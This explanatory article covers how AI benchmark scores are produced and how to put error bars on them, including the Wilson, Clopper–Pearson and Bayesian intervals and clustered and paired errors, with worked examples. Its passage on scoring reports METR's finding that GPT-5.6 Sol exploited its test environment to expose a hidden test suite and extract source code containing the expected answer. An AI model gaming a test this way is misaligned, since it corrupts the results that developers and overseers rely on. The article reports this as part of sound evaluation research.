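# Estimating AI capabilities from limited, self-reported and leaked evaluation results

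## What lies between a model's ability and a published score?

Developers, customers and governments judge AI models largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. The score is usually the share that the model got right. Developers report these scores in launch announcements and in "system cards", which document their testing of a new model. Some companies also use the scores to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

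A published score depends on a series of decisions as well as on the model's ability. The developer makes some of these decisions, the tester makes others, and a few are default settings that nobody thought about. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities, even though test items in the training data and mistakes in the answer key can distort them.

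### From checkpoint to headline

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported the claim with some of its qualifying details, so the figure is a good example to trace backwards.

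A published score comes from testing a checkpoint, one saved version of a model. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and these differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards; unless the card specifies otherwise, its scores come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. Outside testers may get a different version. METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests advanced models, had only an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. A version without safeguards may well score higher on a hacking test because it does not refuse the work. The right version to test depends on whether the goal is to learn what the model could do or what customers will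 encounter.

Then someone picks the items to score, and some may be left out even when the benchmark is a fixed list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, notes in a post on the benchmarking process that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. In this benchmark, models have to fix real software problems from popular Python projects. In the Astra comparison, OpenAI's model had a score on all 122 tasks and Fable 5.2 had a score on 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

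The nine missing tasks make up 7.4% of the test. Full credit on all nine would have raised Fable's average by 7.4% of the distance between that average and 100, which would close the 5.5-point gap only if Fable had averaged about 25% or less on the other 113. A model with an average that low would be unlikely to get full credit on all nine. The missing tasks alone are therefore unlikely to explain the lead, though a comparison on the 113 shared tasks would have been cleaner.

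The next factor is the harness, the software that presents items to the model, gives it tools and scores its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the part that runs and grades the test from the part that lets the model act (often called a scaffold), and points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together. On SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moves the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. On simpler tests the set-up matters less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance alone could produce on so few questions.

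Along with the harness, evaluators choose a computing budget, which governs how long the model may reason before it answers. OpenAI ran Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum. Evaluators call the use of prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance elicitation. Poor elicitation produces a score below what the model can do, and the cause can be as mundane as the choice of programming interface. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test built around simulated customers, between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but an evaluator who wants to know the limit of what is possible needs the best product available. Tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test.

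The company that hosts a model can also change the result. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short, and some returned errors that the harness counted as failures. With one host, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same. Epoch AI considers such bugs and instabilities the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models, whose scores are most in demand.

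The model then makes its attempts, each a single try at one item, and the harness scores them. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the evaluator needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same item. OpenAI reported that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. Counting a question as correct if any of the five attempts succeeded would usually give a higher score for the same answers.

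A single attempt can also be scored too low or too high. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item by finding a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Its engineers also warn that an item is probably broken if a strong model fails it on every one of many attempts. METR (2026) reports the opposite problem in its summary of a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any public model it had run on the same harness, and concluded that the result depended heavily on how it identified and counted these attempts.

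The last step is deciding what to publish, and the model's developer may have a say in it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. In a starker case, METR carried out an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of a recent speed-up in its progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and that METR conceded that readers now have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

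### The quantity wanted and the estimate in hand

A published score measures how often a model succeeded on the items in a test, such as a set of 198 science questions. People usually want to know how often it would succeed on a wide class of tasks under stated conditions. For example, they may want to know how often a particular checkpoint, with a given set of tools and a given budget, would fix the sort of bug that professional programmers work on.

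*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. If a model answered the same 198 questions a thousand times, its benchmark accuracy would be known almost exactly, but it might still do better or worse on another 198 questions of the same sort. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is therefore larger. NIST notes in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

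To infer a model's ability from its score, statisticians need an assumption about where the test questions came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", which lets him treat the score as evidence about an underlying skill. This assumption is useful but untrue, because test writers create or collect questions they know how to score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this skews benchmarks towards tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals may change along the way.

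Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can verify directly. They call it construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. Statistics on the test items cannot establish this without evidence from outside the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gathered such evidence by giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models that top Epoch AI's capability index, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Because this was one employer applying its own standard, the result cannot show how large the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work is elsewhere. But researchers at Princeton University, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, also point to a growing number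 of field reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than their benchmark results suggested.

### Three kinds of error

An estimate can miss the quantity wanted for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

Random error comes from chance in which items are included in the test and in how the model answers them. Using four times as many items cuts it in half. Repeated attempts at the same items help only up to a point, because they average out the chance in the answers but not in the choice of items. The error bar printed beside a score normally covers only random error.

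Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so collecting more data does not reduce it. Its causes include a faulty answer key, a weak scaffold, and test items that the model saw in training.

An invented example shows how a score can differ from a model's ability even when the sample is large. Suppose a model would solve 70% of the tasks in a wide class if it could finish its answers. An evaluator draws 2,500 tasks at random from that class and allows one attempt at each. Unknown to her, the hosting company cuts off one in ten answers, whether or not they would have been correct, and the test harness marks every cut-off answer as a failure. The expected score is therefore 0.9 × 70% = 63%. The random error is small with so many tasks, and if she observes exactly 63%, she can report a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 65%. (The method used to calculate such an interval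 would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) She then tests the model on 10,000 tasks and gets 63% again, which narrows the interval to between 62% and 64%. The true value of 70% is outside both intervals, and farther from the second.

Her arithmetic is correct, but the interval describes a different quantity, the model's success rate when a tenth of its answers go missing. She would have to read the transcripts or try another host to find the fault.

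Selection error arises after measurement and depends on who reports the results and which ones they report. If a developer runs a model on twelve benchmarks and publishes only the seven on which it beats its rivals, a reader who takes those scores as typical will overestimate the model, even if each score is accurate. Adding more items to each benchmark would hardly help, but publishing the other five results would. Selection can also bias results downwards, because a developer has reason to prefer a low score on a test of whether a model could help build a weapon.

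### Why the evidence is usually incomplete

Few published scores come with enough information to rule out all of this. Many tests are small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 items, and HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164. Tests are also often run only a few times. Epoch AI, citing cost, averaged four runs in its comparison of hosts instead of the usual 8 to 32. Developers test their models on different sets of benchmarks, so tables that compare several models tend to have missing scores. Most scores are also self-reported, meaning that the model's developer measured and published them. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Leaked scores, which circulate before a release, may come without even the checkpoint or harness specified.

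Outsiders could fill some of the gaps, but they work under restrictions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the terms let OpenAI withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and choose which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

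The cost of testing is one reason a published score may not reflect a model's ability. Long tasks take a lot of computing to run, and hard ones are expensive to create. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the head of a testing company whose client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A shortage of hard tasks makes estimates less precise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could establish an upper limit.

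The other factor is testing time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. A language model did much of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors. Many developers disclose no testing period. The first five rows below come from that list and the last from METR's summary.

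| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

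The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. With less time, evaluators drop items, attempts or whole questions. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop. Testers can't always make full use of the days they get, since several of them may share a single connection with a usage cap, Axios reports.

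Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outsiders get short windows and limited access because companies voluntarily let them test unreleased models: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

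## How wide is the error bar on a small test?

Luck can have a large effect on the score of a short test, and readers can estimate roughly how large from the number of items and the number the model got right. They often have to do this themselves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

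In the simplest case, one model attempts each item once, and the items are independent. Related items and repeated attempts need other formulas.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose a model would succeed on a share p of all items of a certain kind. An evaluator draws one item at random and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On average the record equals p. It misses that average by 1 − p when the model succeeds, which happens with probability p, and by p when the model fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared miss, called the variance, is therefore

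p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes on N items has a variance of Np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by N. This divides the variance by N² and leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator uses the observed score in its place. By the central limit theorem, scores from many repeats of a large test with fresh items would form roughly a bell curve around p, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions and suggests printing the standard error beneath every score.

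A model that answers 158 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly scores 79.8%. The standard error is √(0.798 × 0.202/198) = 0.0285, or 2.85 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, either side of the score, from 74.2% to 85.4%. Like most error bars, it covers only random error.

The interval narrows with the square root of N, so halving its width takes four times as many questions. At a score of 80%, an interval of 2 points either side takes about 1,540 questions, and 1 point either side takes about 6,150. The width also depends on the score: on 198 questions, it is 7 points either side at a score of 50% but only 3 at a score of 95%. This narrowing is reasonable when the observed score is close to the true rate, because a model that nearly always succeeds gives steadier scores, but on a small test the two may not be close.

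### Where the usual interval breaks

If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, its observed score is 100% and the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies that the model never fails, which 20 questions can't establish. Likewise, a score of 0 out of 20 gives false certainty that the model never succeeds, which matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities.

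With 19 out of 20 right, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. The top end also passes 100% with 17 or 18 right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results. One set of results came from a 20-question test in which models had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter, and the other came from a 15-question mathematics contest.

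The interval would still miss the true rate too often even if an evaluator cut it off at 100% and treated perfect scores as a special case. Suppose the true rate is 95%. The model then has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of getting all 20 questions right, which shrinks the interval to a single point at 100% and excludes the true rate. Unusually low scores add a few more misses, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate in only 64% of tests.

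### Three intervals for small tests

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes where the standard error comes from. It considers each possible true rate p, works out the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The ends of the interval are the two solutions of a quadratic equation, (S/N − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/N, where S is the number of successes and z is 1.96. In a form that fits in a spreadsheet:

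centre = (S + z²/2)/(N + z²)

half-width = z/(N + z²) × √(S(N − S)/N + z²/4)

Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of Wilson's interval is the score the model would have got with roughly four extra items, half of them correct. These extra items pull the interval towards 50% when N is small and hardly matter when N is large. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a text classifier that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. The usual interval is 76.3% to 99.6%, and Wilson's is 71.9% to 95.5%.

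The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which S or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which S or fewer would. This guarantees that the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is. Because successes come in whole numbers, the method usually can't hit 95% exactly, so it makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow.

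The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

This is a beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to p^S × (1 − p)^(N − S). Cutting off 2.5% of the area at each end leaves a 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and the prior. A 95% confidence interval can't be read this way, because its 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if the test were repeated many times.

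| Result | Usual | Wilson | Beta, uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 100% |
| 158 of 198 | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% | 74% to 85% |

For a typical GPQA Diamond score, all four methods give the same result to the nearest percentage point. The choice of method matters when the test is much smaller or the score is close to 0% or 100%.

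### How often each interval contains the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues argue against the advice to rely on the central limit theorem, and they tested the alternatives on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (N = 3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000. They then built intervals by each method, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how many contained the true rate. The results barely changed when they repeated the process five times with new random numbers.

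At N = 100, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times and measures how much the score varies, also contained the true rate too rarely. For a perfect score, it gives an interval of zero width, because resampling 20 successes always produces 20 successes. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide.

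Arawjo ran newer simulations with 12 fixed true rates from 2% to 98%. He also tried the methods on real results by drawing small random subsets from large benchmarks and treating the score on the full benchmark as the true rate. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

| Items | Usual, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Usual, real benchmarks | Wilson, real benchmarks |
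|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The usual interval does worse in the simulations partly because seven of the 12 rates are at or below 10%, or at or above 90%, where it is weakest. On real benchmarks it was nearly right by 100 items, which gives some support to Miller's side, at least for tests of that size with middling scores. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how many items are enough to make the usual formula safe, because that depends on the circumstances. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and perform no worse on large tests, which is hard to dispute for a single score.

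Averages can hide bad cases. In Arawjo's worst combination of true rate and test size, the usual interval contained the true rate only 16.6% of the time. The lowest coverage was 90.8% for the Wilson interval and 81% for a Bayesian interval, while Clopper–Pearson never fell below 95%. An evaluator who must not understate the uncertainty therefore has a reason to accept Clopper–Pearson's wider intervals. Arawjo, however, recommends Wilson for scores of this kind and reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

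*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, proposes the Wilson interval for as few as three attempts and describes its coverage with so few attempts as near the stated level. This overstates the coverage for a very reliable agent. If the true success rate is 95%, the Wilson interval from three attempts contains it only when all three succeed, which happens 86% of the time.

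### What the uniform prior assumes

The uniform prior behind Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) assumes that the true success rate is as likely to be between 0% and 10% as between 80% and 90%. It carries about as much weight as two imaginary attempts, one success and one failure. Few evaluators actually believe that assumption. For example, someone testing a new version of a model that scored 85% last month doesn't think 5% and 85% are equally likely.

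The Beta interval also had an advantage in the main simulation, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. A credible interval's coverage is then correct on average by construction. They therefore repeated the test, still assuming a uniform prior, with true rates bunched around 83%, 50% and 17%, and with single fixed rates. With the bunched rates, the intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem faded fairly quickly as N grew. Coverage generally stayed at or above that of the usual interval.

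The choice of prior can change the estimate substantially when there is little data. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 33% and a 95% interval from 11% to 61%. An evaluator who expected failure, perhaps because earlier models had all failed, might start from Beta(2, 8), which is equivalent to two successes in ten earlier attempts. Her posterior is Beta(5, 15), with a mean of 25% and a 95% interval from 9% to 46%. If the model had instead succeeded in 158 of 198 attempts, the same change of prior would lower the posterior mean by less than 3 percentage points.

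Although a prior can add useful information, a wrong one biases the estimate, and a small test has too few results to correct the bias. This is a problem when a developer reports on its own model, because it could choose a prior that favours the answer it wants. A uniform prior leaves less room for that. Publishing the raw counts is better still, because readers can then apply their own prior.

### A simulated network attack, attempted ten times

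The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. In one of these, "The Last Ones", the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The aim is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

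The observed success rate doubled, but both estimates are very uncertain. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, at 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap is only a rough guide to whether the rates differ, so the comparison needs a separate test.

Fisher's exact test assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good, so the 9 successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 6 against 3 would occur 37% of the time (p = 0.37). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

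Fisher's test is cautious with so few attempts, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, but other methods also leave it unclear whether the newer checkpoint is better. Newcombe's interval for the difference between two proportions, which they describe as an improvement on the usual formula, runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better. Their own Bayesian method, with uniform priors for both checkpoints, puts the probability that the newer one has the higher success rate at about 90%. This is compatible with p = 0.37, which is how often equal checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. An improvement is therefore the better bet, with about a one in ten chance of being wrong.

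A result of p = 0.37 is also poor evidence that nothing changed. Suppose the true success rates were 30% and 60%. With ten attempts per checkpoint, Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in eight. AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt is long, with a budget of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words).

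The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than a count of finished attacks. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. But the steps within an attempt aren't independent, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones. Treating ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 independent results would give an interval of about 5 percentage points either side, which is much too narrow.

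There are other reasons to think the improvement is real. The newer checkpoint completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier one had failed to complete it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the version released to Anthropic's partners in April was much stronger than the early checkpoint, which had been very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These two sources of evidence partly overlap, since Epoch AI's benchmarks include AISI's ranges. Even so, the evidence for an improvement is much stronger than the 6 against 3 result alone.

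All of these intervals apply to one network, because N counts attempts at a single item. The interval from 31% to 83% describes how often the newer checkpoint would complete "The Last Ones" if AISI ran it many more times with the same tools and budget, not how often it would succeed against other networks.

The differences between networks could easily be larger than the error bar. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders and impose no penalty for setting off security alerts, so it can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. AISI also excludes the ranges when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can handle, because it has only two ranges.

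## What do repeated attempts, related questions and paired comparisons change?

AISI's result for "The Last Ones" came from ten attempts at a single item. Most benchmarks instead use hundreds of items, with one attempt at each. An evaluator who can run more tests has to choose between more attempts at each item and more items, which reduce different parts of the error.

### How far repeated attempts help

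A model may solve one item almost every time, fail another almost every time and solve a third about half the time. Miller splits the variance of a score into the differences between items and the luck within each item. If x is the model's success rate on an item,

between = variance of x across items

within = average of x(1 − x) across items

With one attempt at each item, the two parts add up to p(1 − p), so the usual standard error already covers both. Averaging K attempts at each item divides the within part by K but doesn't change the between part. For N items:

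standard error = √((between + within/K)/N)

Suppose a 100-item test has a between part of 0.09 and a within part of 0.16, which fits a model that succeeds half the time on average. One attempt per item gives a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5.0 percentage points. Ten attempts per item reduce it to √(0.106/100), about 3.3 points. Even unlimited attempts would leave √(0.09/100), or 3.0 points, which the evaluator could also get from one attempt at each of 278 items. Using the 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different items would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, which no number of attempts at the original 100 items could do.

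It is easy to mistake 1,000 answers to 100 items for 1,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the true 3.3. Averaging the attempts at each item first, then dividing the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100, accounts for variance both between items and between attempts at the same item, without estimating the two separately.

The gains from extra attempts shrink quickly. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

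Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Miller advises against this. Suppose his evenly spread success rates come from true-or-false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so its success rate on each question becomes either 0 or 1. The within part disappears, but the between part triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single run stays the same, and further attempts can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If success rates are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

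For tests where the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the within-question variance without changing the model's behaviour.

### What NIST's statistical models add

The variance between items matters only for what NIST calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns those 100 items alone, so the evaluator can leave that variance out, and ten attempts per item then give a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points.

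Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula's intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy its intervals were valid, but using several attempts per item narrowed them, and a generalised linear mixed model narrowed them further. This kind of model treats the log-odds of success as a sum of terms such as the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty, with the difficulties drawn from a common distribution. The added precision depends on extra assumptions that may be wrong, though the method offers some ways to check them.

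The fitted model also separates the variance between attempts from the variance between questions. The AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task were more consistent from attempt to attempt but differed more from question to question. Repeated attempts would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, while extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

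On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties bore little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. A test balanced between "hard" and "easy" questions using such labels may therefore not be balanced for AI models.

NIST has also drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

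### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. Reading tests break this assumption when they include several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss several of them. Statisticians call a group of related questions like this a cluster.

The remedy is a clustered standard error. For each item, take its score minus the average score. Add up these deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total, and add up the squares:

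clustered standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals)/N

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions cover ten passages with ten questions each. If it gets everything right on five passages and everything wrong on the other five, each passage's score is 5 above or 5 below the average of 5. The clustered standard error is √(10 × 25)/100, or 15.8 points, compared with 5.0 from the usual formula, which treats the questions as independent. The 100 questions therefore estimate the model's accuracy only as precisely as ten independent questions would. If successes were unrelated within passages, the two formulas would agree on average.

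Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H consist of questions about passages, while MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
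|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |

Repeated attempts at one item are a cluster too, which is why pooling them as if they were separate items understates the error.

The clustered formula needs many clusters. With only one cluster, the deviations cancel and the formula gives an error of zero. In simulations with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals built from the formula still contained the true rate too rarely. The only method they tried that had the right coverage at every test size was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. The model estimates from the data how much these rates vary around the overall rate. As with the Beta interval, the comparison somewhat favours this model because the simulated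 data follow its assumptions.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take separate tests, the variances of their scores add up. With standard errors of 5 points each, the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. When they take the same test, an unusually hard set of items pulls both scores down, and much of this effect cancels in the difference:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

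Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. If r is 0.5, the error falls from 7.1 points to 5.0. An evaluator with the item-level results doesn't need this formula. She can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and treat the differences as a single set of scores. If the items come in clusters, she applies the clustered formula to those differences.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. The formula gives the same result when r is 0.5 and the two errors are equal. Readers who have only the published scores can therefore roughly check a claimed lead.

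OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a benchmark where the two models shared 113 tasks. Chance could explain that lead if Wang's rule holds for the benchmark and each model attempted each task once. The 95% margin of error would then be between ±6.6 and ±9.2 points for any average score from 15% to 85%.

Pairing also makes repeated attempts more useful. In the 100-item example, suppose both models have the same between and within parts, and their success rates on individual items have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is then:

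| | One attempt per item | Ten attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Same test, paired | 6.0 | 2.6 |

Pairing alone helps only a little here, because luck on single attempts isn't shared between models. Once repeated attempts have averaged out most of that luck, pairing largely cancels the remaining differences between items.

Wang found the same pattern in real results. On the programming test HumanEval, a typical pair of models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing or repeated attempts. Using either one lowers the required difference to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the paired comparisons, randomness in the answers contributed more error than the choice of items. The limit on how much extra attempts can improve a single score therefore matters much less for a paired comparison.

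Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small tests, the paired version of the usual confidence interval also contained the true difference less often than it should. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation together with the two success rates.

### How many items can detect a 3-point gap?

A power calculation turns these errors into a test size. Let V be the variance of the difference between two models on one item. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a test needs

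N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For two models that score near 50% and make one attempt at each item, V is 0.25 if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 7.85 × 0.25/0.03², or about 2,180 items. If each model took a separate test, V would be 0.5 and each test would need about 4,360 items.

In his own example, Miller calculates that 969 items are needed, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. His calculation assumes that the answers contain no randomness, as when the evaluator reads the models' answer probabilities directly. If each model instead makes one attempt per item and his other assumptions stay the same, about 3,900 items are needed. Ten attempts per item would reduce this to about 1,260.

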